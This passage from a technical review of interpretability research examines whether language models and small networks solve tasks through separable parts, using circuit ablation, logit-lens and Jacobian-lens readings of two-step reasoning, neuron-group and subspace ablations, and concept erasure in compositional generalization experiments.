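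In GPT-2 Small, removing the circuit in layer 6's attention block caused the largest drop on both tasks. Performance fell substantially with one distractor and with two, so the circuit is not tied to the sentence patterns used in the search. As a control, the researchers removed five random sets of neurons from the rest of the block, each as large as the circuit, and performance did not suffer. This control, which the arithmetic experiments lacked, rules out the simplest objection, that removing any set of neurons that large would ruin agreement.

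The control does not rule out every kind of general damage, because the random neurons are spread over the whole block, whereas the circuits rely most on attention heads 0, 3 and 7. Removing the same number of neurons from other heads would be a stricter test. A double dissociation between the two tasks would also be stricter, and it looks feasible because the subject and pronoun circuits share few neurons. That small overlap surprised the researchers. Both circuits retrieve the number of an earlier noun, so the model may have learned much the same function twice, as Csordás and colleagues' network did with addition.

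The ablated model's predictions suggest the damage was fairly specific. After "The surgeons behind the dancer", the fifteen most likely next words were mostly the same kinds of word as before, but "were" fell from third place to fifteenth, "are" dropped off the list, and "is" joined it. After "The book from the executives", "were" and "are" replaced "was" and "is". In both cases the model shifted towards agreeing with the nearer noun, as one would expect if it could no longer identify the subject but could still distinguish singular from plural.

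Decoding accuracy alone would not have identified layer 6, because circuits in most attention blocks could sort the openings correctly, and guessing between the two labels is right half the time. Attention blocks at almost any depth can retrieve the subject's number from earlier in the sentence, but feed-forward blocks cannot. Circuits in the feed-forward blocks became more accurate after layer 6, so the subject's number seems to reach the last word at about the layer where ablation does the most harm.

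The researchers also looked for where the model first determines whether a noun is singular or plural. They trained a mask on the grammatical number of the distractor, such as "parents" in "the farmer near the parents", then tested whether the verb still agreed with the subject. Removing the circuit in layer 0's feed-forward block reduced agreement nearly to chance, while removing random neurons had little effect. The mask trained on one noun thus found neurons that the model needs for another, which is good evidence of reuse. But this kind of reuse is built into a transformer, since both nouns pass through the same feed-forward weights.

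The results for GPT-2 Medium were less clear. Removing a circuit from layer 7's attention block impaired the model's choice of reflexive pronouns, but no single removal did much harm to subject-verb agreement. Removing a circuit from the attention block in layer 7 or layer 18 reduced agreement performance slightly. The model still chose the right verb, so it must still have had access to the subject's number. Lepori and colleagues suggest that several blocks compute the number redundantly. If so, removing the circuits in layers 7 and 18 together should do more damage than removing either alone. They also warn that failing to find a circuit does not show that the model lacks the computation.

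### Two-step questions

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, looked for intermediate variables in larger models, without masks. Each of their 18 tasks has the form g(f(x)). In one, x is a book, f gives its author and g gives the author's birth year, so for *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, f gives John Boyne and g gives 1971. A model could find the author first and then the year, or it could have learned to go straight from the title to the year. Other tasks ask for the Spanish translation of a word's antonym ("bogus", "authentic", "auténtico"), the capital of the country where a landmark stands, or twice the sum of a number and 100. The model sees ten solved examples and a new x, and has to infer the task.

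Models often fail two-step questions even when they can do both steps. The compositionality gap is the share of wrong final answers on examples where the model gets each step right separately. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the gap ranged from 20 to 100 percent, depending on the task. On four representative tasks, it shrank from 72 percent in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39 percent in the largest, with no improvement between 70 and 405 billion parameters. Models that write out their reasoning before answering did better. The gap was 18 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini, compared with 49 percent for GPT-4o.

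Some of these failures may come from misunderstanding the task. When the prompt named the operations, as in "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster as models grew larger, and the 70-billion-parameter model came much closer to closing it.

Newer models are also better at combining facts without written reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 percent of two-step questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 31 percent and GPT-4 9.7 percent. The best results for the two newer models came from prompts with filler, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300, which gives a model more positions at which to compute. Greenblatt chose unrelated facts so that models were unlikely to have memorized the combined answer, which makes a direct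 link from question to answer less plausible than for a famous book and its author's birth year. (Gemini's reasoning cannot be switched off, so Greenblatt counted any answer that came with visible reasoning as wrong, and there is a small chance that some reasoning went unseen.)

### Reading the middle layers

To see how Llama 3 reached its correct answers, Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens, a method from nostalgebraist's 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*. A language model predicts a token (a word or piece of a word) by multiplying its last internal state by the unembedding matrix W, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit. The logit lens applies W to the states after earlier layers, as if the model had to answer at that point. In the antonym task, a model that works in two steps should have "authentic" among its top tokens in some middle layer, before "auténtico"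 becomes the top token.

The researchers measured this with the reciprocal rank, which is 1 for the top token, ½ for the second and 1/10 for the tenth. For each example, they took the highest value that an intermediate answer reached at any layer and relevant position. Taking the highest of so many values raises the chance of a lucky hit only slightly. With 28 layers and eight positions there are 224 rankings, and a token picked at random from a vocabulary of 128,000 would have about a 0.35 percent chance of reaching the top two in any of them. A bigger worry is that an intermediate answer is never a random token, so "authentic" might appear just because the model associates it with "bogus".

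Averaged over all correct answers, the intermediate answer showed a clear peak between x and the final answer, but tasks differed widely. Nearly every example of the antonym-Spanish task had a strong trace of the antonym, while almost no example of the task that goes from a film to its director's birth year had a trace of the director. Even among similar arithmetic tasks, whether an intermediate number appeared depended on whether the model had to add 10 or 100 before doubling.

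This is the most important result for the question of structural compositionality. Earlier experiments mostly trained a small network on one or a few tasks and tested whether its solution had parts. Here a single pretrained model seems to reach the final answer through the intermediate one on some tasks but not on others, so the question of whether the model as a whole is compositional may have no single answer. The trace of the intermediate answer was also only weakly related to accuracy across tasks (r² = 0.22, meaning that a linear relation between the two accounts for 22% of the variation in either), and it often appeared when the final answer was wrong.

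Khandelwal and Pavlick describe the examples as falling into two groups, because 82 percent had a reciprocal rank either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. This split is weaker evidence for two distinct mechanisms than it appears, because the range in between covers only ranks 3 to 10, while every rank from 11 to 128,000 gives a value below 0.1. With such a narrow middle range, most examples would land at the extremes even if the strength of the trace varied smoothly.

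### Embedding geometry

Khandelwal and Pavlick then asked why some tasks leave a trace and others don't. A model represents each input token as a vector, e(x), and the unembedding has a vector u(y) for each possible answer y. For some tasks, adding the same vector v to every input might lead roughly to the right answer:

e(x) + v ≈ u(g(f(x)))

Such a task is close to a translation in the geometric sense, meaning a shift by a fixed amount. The model could then go from x to the answer without working out f(x). The researchers estimated the shift for each task from 100 examples and measured how closely it pointed to the right answers on the others. The better the fit, the weaker the trace of an intermediate answer tended to be. The relation was similar in all five models:

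| Model | Examples with a very low or high trace | r² between fit and trace, across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (3B) | 82% | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 (3B) Instruct | 81% | 0.68 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 79% | 0.61 |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 85% | 0.75 |
| OLMo 2 (13B) | 77% | 0.63 |

Khandelwal and Pavlick propose that a model treats a combination as a single primitive if training has given it a good direct representation, and works through the steps otherwise. This would make sense of the mixture, but the correlation for Llama 3 (3B) rests on only twelve tasks, some of them close relatives, such as antonyms in Spanish, German and French. (The researchers excluded the other six because the model solved too few examples.)

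Part of the correlation could also come from the kind of answer a task requires. Birth years all begin with similar tokens, whose vectors may lie close together. A fixed shift could then fit well by giving a result near the average year, without using anything specific to the film. The intermediate answers in these same tasks are people's names, which the logit lens is poorly suited to reading. Comparing each shift with a guess that ignores x would show how much of the fit reflects a link between input and answer.

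### What a missing trace can prove

Because the logit lens scores single tokens, Khandelwal and Pavlick represented each intermediate answer by its first token, which for Martin Scorsese would be something like "Martin". A model could represent the director well without being close to producing his first name. An antonym is usually a single common word, so the contrast between the antonym and film tasks may partly reflect which answers the lens can detect. This limitation can't be the full explanation, since adding 10 and adding 100 both give intermediate numbers that are usually one token long.

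The lens also assumes that middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could rotate its internal state at every layer and still compute the same thing, but the rotated states would make no sense when multiplied by W. Such differences occur in practice. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows a passage on which the logit lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, while a lens trained to correct for the differences between layers produced interpretable output earlier.

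*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which makes the correction in another way. For each layer, a matrix J describes how a small change in the state h affects the model's final state at that position and later ones, averaged over a thousand texts. The lens decodes Jh instead of h, so if J changed nothing, it would be the ordinary logit lens. It finds meaningful concepts in layers where the logit lens gives gibberish, and *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports a modification that makes it better at recovering correct intermediate concepts. Applying the Jacobian lens to the film task is an obvious next step, although the basic version is limited to single tokens and gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model.

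Khandelwal and Pavlick also read the states with a patchscope, which inserts a state into a different prompt, where the model processes it further. The prompt repeats random tokens, which makes the model more likely to name whatever the inserted state represents. The tasks again differed in whether an intermediate answer appeared, but the correlation with geometry fell to r² = 0.30.

They also tested whether the intermediate answers affect the output. For example, they could take a state from a run that translates the antonym of "excessive" into German and insert it into a run that translates the antonym of "bogus" into Spanish. If the state carries the intermediate answer "insufficient", the model should shift towards the Spanish for "insufficient", which neither run would normally give. In the antonym tasks, the score of this new answer rose by 0.20 on average, while the score of the original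 answer fell by 0.95. The score of the other run's final answer, the German word in this example, also rose, by 0.24, so the state carried more than the intermediate answer.

The effects were smaller in tasks about products and companies, and the arithmetic tasks provided no clear evidence that an intermediate number was responsible. The effects were also smaller in examples without a trace. But the researchers chose where to insert the state by looking at examples that had a trace, so they could have missed an intermediate answer stored elsewhere.

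A missing trace therefore shows that the intermediate answer was not close to being the model's next output at the positions and layers examined. This differs from the antonym task and, together with the insertion experiments, makes direct computation more plausible, but the model may still have computed f(x). A clear trace shows that the computation has stages, but not that f and g occupy separate weights, because the researchers did not search for subnetworks or remove any.

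### An intermediate answer may not lead to the next step

The presence of an intermediate answer also needs careful interpretation. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used patchscopes to study questions with up to four steps. On two-step questions, the intermediate answer became readable before the final one, as expected. On four-step questions in Llama 3 (8B), the final answer became readable at the last word at layer 4.2 on average, while the first intermediate answer became readable at the subject of the question only at layer 5.6. They suggest that models recall many related facts early and select among them later, instead of working through the chain in order. However, a patchscope lets the model continue processing the inserted state, so some of the apparent early recall may happen after the insertion.

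Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found that a model can produce the correct intermediate answer but get the final answer wrong. They trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts, each linking one entity to another, and on two-step questions that used only some of those facts. The model could answer new two-step questions if the second fact had appeared in two-step training questions. If it had learned the second fact only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance, even though the lower layers produced the right intermediate entity.

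Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the lower layers look up single facts, while the upper layers only turn the result into an output. A two-step question needs the upper layers to do a second lookup, which they have learned to do only for facts that appeared in the second step during training. Csordás and colleagues predicted this difficulty for a × b × c. When Zhang and colleagues made the upper four layers use the same weights as the lower four, the model succeeded on every kind of two-step question.

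Besides the weights, interference between the two steps may be an obstacle. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Khandelwal and Pavlick's questions. The researchers prompted the model with each step separately, such as the author of *1984* and the birth year of George Orwell, and recorded its internal state as a vector each time. They then subtracted the average for similar prompts and measured the angle between the two vectors. Vectors at right angles should interfere least. In Llama 3 (3B), groups of questions with more overlap between the vectors had lower accuracy (r = −0.855). Averaging over groups makes the correlation look stronger than it is for single questions, but the measure also helped to identify individual failures without running the combined question. The paper did not compare questions with and without a trace of the intermediate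 answer, so it is unclear whether interference mainly affects questions that the model solves in two steps.

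## Selective damage from ablating groups of neurons and subspaces

Without training a mask, researchers can still look for the part of a network that performs a task. They estimate how much each neuron matters to the task, ablate the neurons that matter most, and test the network on other tasks. This avoids a search that can assemble a subnetwork from unrelated weights, and it is practical for models far larger than GPT-2.

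Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, did this with six language models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks from four domains, which they chose because brain research links each domain to a different network in the human brain. Every prompt has an alternative version with a different right answer:

| Domain | Tasks | Prompt and alternative | Right answers |
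|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | "The actresses" / "The actress" | stand / stands |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | "132 − 129 =" / "130 − 129 =" | 3 / 1 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | A rubber duck / an iron chain dropped into water | floats / sinks |
| Social reasoning | 9 | "Ali just won" / "Ali just lost" the competition | joyful / sad |

The formal domain covers arithmetic, logic and computer code.

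### Choosing neurons and ablating them

To choose neurons, the researchers used attribution patching, which gives each neuron the score

(z − z′) × slope,

where z is the neuron's value on the original prompt and z′ its value on the alternative. The slope is the change in the model's preference for the right answer per unit of change in the neuron. If a neuron goes from 3 to 1 and its slope is 0.2, its score is 0.4. A neuron that responds strongly to the difference but has no influence on the answer scores zero. The score estimates the effect of swapping the neuron's value, without a separate run of the model for each neuron.

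For each task, Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1 percent of neurons in the feed-forward modules, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They computed the scores only at the last token of the prompt, so the selection could miss neurons that contribute to the task at earlier tokens. The sets for two tasks in the same domain had an average IoU of 12.9 percent, compared with 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains. Random sets of this size would have an IoU of about 0.05 percent, so even tasks from different domains share many more neurons than expected by chance.

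The researchers then ablated the neurons chosen for one task while the model did a second task. They used counterfactual ablation, which replaced the neurons' values with those from an alternative prompt for the second task. For example, neurons chosen for subject-verb agreement would take their values from "130 − 129" while the model worked on "132 − 129". If the model still answers 3, those neurons matter little to the subtraction.

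| Model | Drop in accuracy, same domain (points) | Drop in accuracy, different domain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 23.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 24.0 | 2.1 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 26.4 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.2 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.8 | 2.3 |
| Mistral-Large-123B | 23.1 | 2.7 |

Han and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether the domains explain this gap. They shuffled the domain labels among the tasks 10,000 times and recomputed the gap each time. In every model, the real gap was larger than practically all the shuffled ones (p < 0.0001).

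Formal reasoning has the most weight in the averages because it supplies 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs. Across the six models, the same-domain drop was 32.0 points for formal reasoning, 20.4 for language, 16.0 for physical reasoning and 7.9 for social reasoning. For social reasoning, the difference between same-domain and cross-domain damage was not statistically significant (p = 0.074 or 0.146, depending on the direction of the comparison). Another table lists the same-domain drop for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as 18.3 points instead of 24.0, and the lower figure matches the average when each domain is weighted equally. The formal domain also contains closely related tasks, such as the same kind of sum written in digits and in words, so some of its damage may come from ablating neurons for one operation rather than for formal reasoning in general.

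### How much the model loses

Counterfactual ablation pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer, so it can do more harm than simply removing information. Han and colleagues repeated the experiment in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with mean and zero ablation. Each cell gives the drop in the same domain, then the drop in other domains, in percentage points:

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
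|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

All three methods do more damage within a domain than across domains, which makes it unlikely that the pattern is a side effect of one kind of replacement. But they give different estimates of how much the neurons matter. With mean ablation, the model loses less than 2 points on physical and social reasoning, so it can usually do these tasks without the selected neurons' information.

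Ablating more neurons does more damage, but the damage is less selective. After counterfactual ablation of the top 5 percent of neurons, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct lost 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 across domains. The model therefore seems to have small groups of specialized neurons among many shared ones, rather than four separate compartments.

Unlike Han and colleagues, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for circuits that could do a task with everything else ablated. They found a weaker division in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Circuits for tasks about grammar and word meaning overlapped only slightly more with each other (median IoU 0.15) than with circuits for reasoning and factual knowledge (0.11). The division was clearer when they ran one task's circuit on another task. The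 median circuit recovered 11 percent of the model's performance on another language task, but only 1 to 5 percent when the circuit and the task came from different groups.

### Do the domains come from the wording?

Tasks in the same domain often use similar words, so shared neurons might reflect vocabulary instead of reasoning. Han and colleagues grouped the tasks automatically by neuron overlap and compared the groups with the four domains, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78, while grouping by the best of four measures of prompt similarity scored 0.39. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than expected from their wording.

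As a further control, the researchers ran the analysis on GPT-2 small, which could do the language tasks but failed the reasoning tasks. The analysis separated language from everything else but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another, which suggests the divisions don't come from the prompts alone. But the comparison is rough, because 0.1 percent of GPT-2 small's feed-forward neurons is only about 37, and overlaps between such small sets are noisy.

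The choice of domains also matters. In three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, set to zero the 2 percent of neurons most active for one domain relative to others. Removing the neurons for Chinese from Mistral-7B reduced the probability it typically gave to the correct next token of Chinese text by a factor of about 5,000, beyond the effect of removing random neurons. Its predictions on English text were almost unaffected.

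For academic subjects, by contrast, none of 939,008 neurons had more than 60 percent of its activity in a single subject, and removing a subject's neurons harmed performance on that subject at most 2.4 times as much as on the others. Yet a linear probe could identify the subject with over 85 percent accuracy. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that separate groups of neurons form only where the training text divides into different kinds of tokens, as it does between languages.

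That conclusion is difficult to reconcile with Han and colleagues' results, since physical and social questions are both in ordinary English. One possible reason is that the two studies selected neurons differently. A neuron can be active in every subject and still affect the answer in only one, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that gradient-based methods might find other neurons. Another is that Armstrong and colleagues' domains differ in topic, while Han and colleagues' differ in the kind of reasoning required. Both studies do group code with mathematics. Removing the neurons for code lowered accuracy on mathematical word problems by 16 to 24 points more than removing random neurons did, which fits with code and arithmetic sharing neurons in the larger models.

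### Rotating the activity before removing part of it

All these methods remove whole neurons. To separate functions that share neurons, Saha and colleagues use a matrix Q that turns a layer's activity h into new coordinates:

z = Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_rest)

The block z_A is meant for task A, z_B for task B, and z_rest for everything else. One simple readout is trained to produce the right answers to task A from z_A alone, and another to do the same for task B from z_B. Training adjusts Q and the readouts together while the network's weights stay fixed.

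To ablate task A's subspace, the researchers compute z, set z_A to zero, and turn the result back into ordinary activity with h′ = Q⁻¹z. They do this at every time step and let the network continue from h′.

The sum-and-difference network from the first section shows why this can work where removing neurons fails. Its hidden units carry h₁ = b + c and h₂ = b − c, where b stands for blue and c for circle. A rotation by 45 degrees gives

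z₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 = √2·b and z₂ = (h₂ − h₁)/√2 = −√2·c.

Colour and shape now have separate coordinates. Setting z₁ to zero and rotating back gives h′ = (c, −c). The colour output is then ½c − ½c = 0, and the shape output is ½c + ½c = c. The network therefore loses colour and keeps shape.

A weight mask can separate colour from shape in that small network, but not in every network. Suppose another layer passes on b + c and b − c, each through a single weight of 1. Each weight carries both colour and shape, so no mask on this layer can remove one and keep the other, although a rotation still separates them. Failing to find a suitable neuron or weight mask therefore doesn't rule out that the two can be separated.

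### The double-dissociation index

Saha and colleagues tested the method on recurrent networks with 256 hidden units. Each network learned eleven tasks. Pointing in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger are two of these tasks, and they require different computations.

To measure the separation, let S_A and S_B be the drops in accuracy on each task when the researchers ablate its own subspace. Let C_A and C_B be the drops when they ablate the other task's subspace. The double-dissociation index is

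max(0, min(S_A, S_B) − max(C_A, C_B)).

This measure subtracts the larger unintended drop from the smaller intended one, so one clean result cannot make up for a bad one. Csordás and colleagues' removals of the two addition subnetworks would score 0.79 − 0.08 = 0.71. Their removals of addition and multiplication in the feedforward network would score only about 0.03.

The results depended on the recurrent network's activation function. Softplus is smooth and never negative, while tanh keeps values between −1 and 1.

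| Method of separation | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing single neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General invertible linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The often-quoted range of 0.59 to 0.73 comes from the softplus network, whose neurons were already specialized. The tanh network is more important because someone who ablated only its neurons would have judged it entangled. Even the best division of its neurons found by a trained search scored only 0.08, but a rotation revealed a moderate double dissociation.

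A general linear map can also stretch and skew the activity, so it can separate directions that are not at right angles. This made the difference in another task, where a network saw motion and colour together and a signal told it which to report. Neither single neurons nor rotations separated motion from colour, but a linear map did:

| Subspace ablated | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
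|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Motion | 51% | 84% |
| Colour | 85% | 56% |

Saha and colleagues tested whether the map's flexibility alone could explain the separation. They tried random maps that stretched the activity by the same amounts, and maps trained on shuffled answers. These scored 0.0009 and 0.010 on average, compared with 0.261 for the real maps, so the separation depends on structure in the network.

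Even with these controls, an intervention may work through a pathway the network doesn't normally use, as Grant and colleagues worry. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this can happen when experimenters swap the values in a subspace that mixes two directions. One direction carries the information but has no effect on the output, and the other is dormant but could affect it. Zeroing can cause the same problem. If the two directions have values (x, 0), removing the part along their diagonal leaves (x/2, −x/2), so the dormant direction now varies with x.

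### Why retrieval is weaker evidence

Saha and colleagues also applied the method to pretrained vision and language models, but did not measure which abilities those models lost. The recurrent networks had a separate accuracy for each task, whereas a pretrained model has no single output that measures how well it represents "style" or "syntax". They therefore trained Q on examples that share one property but not the other, such as one scene in two artistic styles. They then tested whether nearby examples in each subspace shared the intended property.

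With a general linear map, an image's nearest neighbours in the style subspace of Swin-Base, a vision transformer, were 16 times as likely to share its style as those in the content subspace. The ratio was 7 with a rotation and 1.1 when individual neurons were divided between the two subspaces. Language models followed a similar pattern for syntax and meaning. In ResNet50, the network from the odd-one-out experiments, even the general linear map reached a ratio of only 1.2.

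Retrieval, like probing, shows what information a layer contains but not whether later layers use it, because it removes nothing from the running model. In the motion-and-colour network, for example, a single direction in the activity predicted the strength of the motion well (R² = 0.77), but ablating that direction changed accuracy by less than half a point. Saha and colleagues identify the missing experiment, which is to remove the content subspace and test whether the model loses object recognition but can still judge texture.

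### Broad domains and steps within a task

Lepori and colleagues defined structural compositionality in terms of the parts of one task, whereas Han and colleagues' ablations compare separate tasks. A model might have one group of neurons for arithmetic and another for grammar, yet answer "149 + 577 + 205" without computing the intermediate sum, 726. Ablating the arithmetic neurons would ruin the answer whether or not the model computed that sum.

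The same result can even be evidence for separation at one level and against it at the other. When two tasks in the same domain depend on the same neurons, Han and colleagues count this as evidence of modularity. But if those tasks were addition and multiplication, and a larger problem required both, the result would suggest that the problem's subroutines are hard to separate. Conversely, a network could handle "inside" and "number", which are both judgements about shapes, in separate subnetworks without any division between broad domains.

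Saha and colleagues' other task pairs show how comparing whole tasks can miss a subroutine. In one pair, the first task was to compare two stimuli, and the second was to compare them after a delay, which also requires memory. The index never exceeded 0.052 for this pair, as one would expect if both tasks use the same comparison, even if memory has its own subspace. Finding that subspace would require looking for damage to the delayed task alone.

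The motion-and-colour task is closer to a test of subroutines, because the network receives both kinds of evidence together and uses the same outputs for both. But each answer depends on only one kind, whereas Inside-Contact requires a network to combine two judgements.

In one demonstration, Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they set the top 5 percent of language neurons to zero, the model still got the physics right but made grammatical errors. When they set the physical-reasoning neurons to zero, it wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions. This is a double dissociation within one task, but they showed it for only a single question. Scoring grammar and physics separately over many such answers would show whether it holds in general.

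## A subnetwork that generalizes better than the whole network

In most of the experiments so far, the training data already included the combinations tested later. Kumon and Yanaka instead left one grammatical pattern out of a transformer's training data and then searched the trained weights for a subnetwork that could handle it. In one case, the full network got 47 percent of the new sentences right, while the subnetwork got 91 percent. But the researchers had trained the mask on sentences with the missing pattern, so the subnetwork's higher score may not reflect a hidden ability to generalize.

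### Familiar phrases in new places

A prepositional phrase such as "on the table" can modify almost any noun. In the training set, it only ever modifies a direct object. Sentences like these illustrate the difference:

| Pattern left out | Training sentence | New sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase on an indirect object | The teacher sent the book on the shelf to Emma. | The friend gave the girl in the room a hat. |
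| Phrase on a subject | The cook cleaned a plate on the shelf. | The friend in the room broke a cup. |

Subjects and indirect objects without such phrases are common in training, so the new sentences combine familiar parts. But each pattern adds a difficulty. In the indirect-object pattern, "in the room" can separate "gave" from its direct object, "a hat". In the subject pattern, the phrase comes near the start of the sentence, where no such phrase appeared in training, so a network might fail because of the position rather than the grammar.

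Kumon and Yanaka trained one network to translate English into Japanese and another to do semantic parsing, which converts a sentence into a logical formula that states who did what to whom. Each network had three encoder layers and three decoder layers. A program generated 80,000 training sentences from about 770 words. They avoided pretrained models because ordinary text contains many phrases attached to subjects and indirect objects.

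They then froze the weights and split the sentences with the missing pattern into two parts. They used one part to train a mask over single weights, by subnetwork probing, and the other to test the result. An answer had to match the correct one exactly. These are the averages over three runs:

| Task and pattern | Full network | Subnetwork | Subnetwork on familiar patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, indirect objects | 47.0% | 91.4% | 99.8% |
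| Parsing, indirect objects | 55.3% | 91.2% | 94.3% |
| Translation, subjects | 0.0% | 57.0% | 96.5% |
| Parsing, subjects | 0.1% | 12.4% | 98.3% |

The full networks got nearly 100 percent on familiar patterns, and the subnetworks did almost as well. The subject results are much weaker, and the 57 percent in translation varied widely between runs (±18.8 points).

### Erasing syntax layer by layer

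To find out how the subnetworks reach their answers, Kumon and Yanaka erased grammatical information and measured how much performance fell. Elazar and colleagues' amnesic probing also erased information, but from only one layer at a time, because it often had to delete dozens of dimensions. *LEACE* (2023) introduced the gentler erasure method that Lepori and colleagues used on an arithmetic network, and concept scrubbing, which applies that method to every layer.

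At each layer, the program replaces the values h with Ph + b. It chooses the matrix P and the vector b to change h as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can predict the erased feature better than one that always gives the same answer. The program has to work through the layers in order because erasing a feature from layer 1 changes the input to layer 2. A correction calculated for layer 2 of the unaltered network might therefore leave some of the feature behind.

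Kumon and Yanaka erased two kinds of syntactic information, constituency (where each phrase begins and ends) and dependency (how words relate to one another, such as "girl" being the indirect object of "gave"). They also erased narrower features, such as the boundaries of indirect objects that contain a prepositional phrase, like "the girl in the room".

Erasing all constituency information reduced the subnetworks' accuracy on new sentences to almost zero, for both tasks and both patterns. Erasing all dependency information did the same in parsing but not in translation. So the subnetworks generally depend on syntax. More surprisingly, erasing only the constituency information for modified indirect objects lowered accuracy on the indirect-object pattern but left it well above zero. A shorter account of the work in Japanese, *構成的汎化における Transformerの内部機序の分析* (九門 and 谷中, 2025), gives the remaining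 accuracy as roughly 10 to 40 percent. Erasing the corresponding dependency information lowered accuracy less.

Kumon and Yanaka count a solution as compositional if it consistently builds its answer from the sentence's syntactic structure. They argue that such a solution could not translate "the girl in the room" as an indirect object without the erased information, so accuracy should have fallen to zero. Since it didn't, they conclude that the subnetwork also uses a non-compositional method. They do not identify this method, but it could be something like keeping "in the room" with whichever noun comes just before it. That rule would count as non-compositional by their definition because it ignores the noun's grammatical role. But it is general, and a network could easily have a separate part for it. Their conclusion is therefore about the use of syntax, and a network could fail their test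 and still be structurally compositional.

The subject pattern gave nearly the opposite result. Erasing the constituency of modified subjects did almost as much damage as erasing all constituency, so the subnetwork for this pattern seems to use the right syntax when it succeeds. The subnetwork with 91 percent accuracy looks partly non-compositional, while the ones with 57 and 12 percent accuracy look more compositional on the sentences they get right.

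Erasing the constituency of modified *direct* objects even raised accuracy on the subject pattern, especially in parsing. Kumon and Yanaka infer that the subnetwork was overfitted to phrases modifying direct objects, and that this lowered its accuracy when the phrase modified a subject. The rise also suggests that the network represents the two kinds of modified noun at least partly separately, since erasing a single "modified noun" feature should have lowered accuracy on subjects too.

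### How complete was the erasure?

The conclusion about indirect objects depends on the erasure being complete. LEACE blocks only linear classifiers, and a network can use information they miss. Suppose that after erasure a unit is 0 for modified indirect objects and either −1 or 1, equally often, for everything else. Both groups average 0, so a linear classifier trained in the usual way learns nothing from the unit. But a feed-forward module could compute the unit's absolute value and separate the groups perfectly.

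Kumon and Yanaka think such leftovers are negligible because erasing all the syntax usually reduced accuracy to near zero, so the networks must store most of it in a linear form. This is a good argument about the full erasure, but a narrow erasure removes less and might leave usable traces. Kumon and Yanaka also trained linear probes on the encoder's last layer after erasure. In nearly every case, the probes labelled every word correctly in 0 percent of sentences.

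The probe result doesn't establish that erasure was complete, because a linear probe can't detect nonlinear traces and scoring whole sentences hides partial success. A probe that labelled 60 percent of words correctly would get all ten words of a sentence right only 0.6 percent of the time. The largest exception, 9.7 percent, came after erasing all dependency information, so incomplete erasure may help explain why the model could still translate afterward.

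The erasure did not seem to do much general damage. The researchers tested whether a probe could still translate each content word by itself, which requires no syntax. In the indirect-object subnetwork, the probe got every content word right in 87.9 percent of sentences before erasure, 83.8 percent after erasing constituency, and 89.3 percent after erasing dependency.

The paper's comparison of the two tasks is also contradictory. It reports that erasing syntax reduced accuracy less in parsing than in translation, and concludes that parsing relied *more* on syntax. A smaller drop would normally indicate less reliance, so the comparison is not good evidence either way.

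### Changes during training

Kumon and Yanaka also tracked the networks over 500 epochs of training. Accuracy rose quickly on familiar patterns but slowly on new ones. In translation, the full network's accuracy on the indirect-object pattern stopped rising at around epoch 200, but the subnetwork's kept improving to the end. The full network and the subnetwork differed much less in parsing, perhaps because logical formulas show the structure of a sentence more explicitly than Japanese does.

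The researchers then erased syntax from the translation subnetworks found at different epochs. After epoch 200, the subnetworks' accuracy without syntax barely changed, while the intact subnetworks continued to improve. They conclude that the network learned the non-compositional method early and kept it, and gradually added a method that uses syntax.

This is reasonable, although a constant score does not prove that the same mechanism produced it throughout. The later improvement must come from the network's training rather than the mask search, because a mask has as many weights to choose from at epoch 200 as at epoch 500. Training was making something in the weights more useful for the missing pattern, even though the full network's answers hardly improved.

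### What a mask trained on the missing pattern can show

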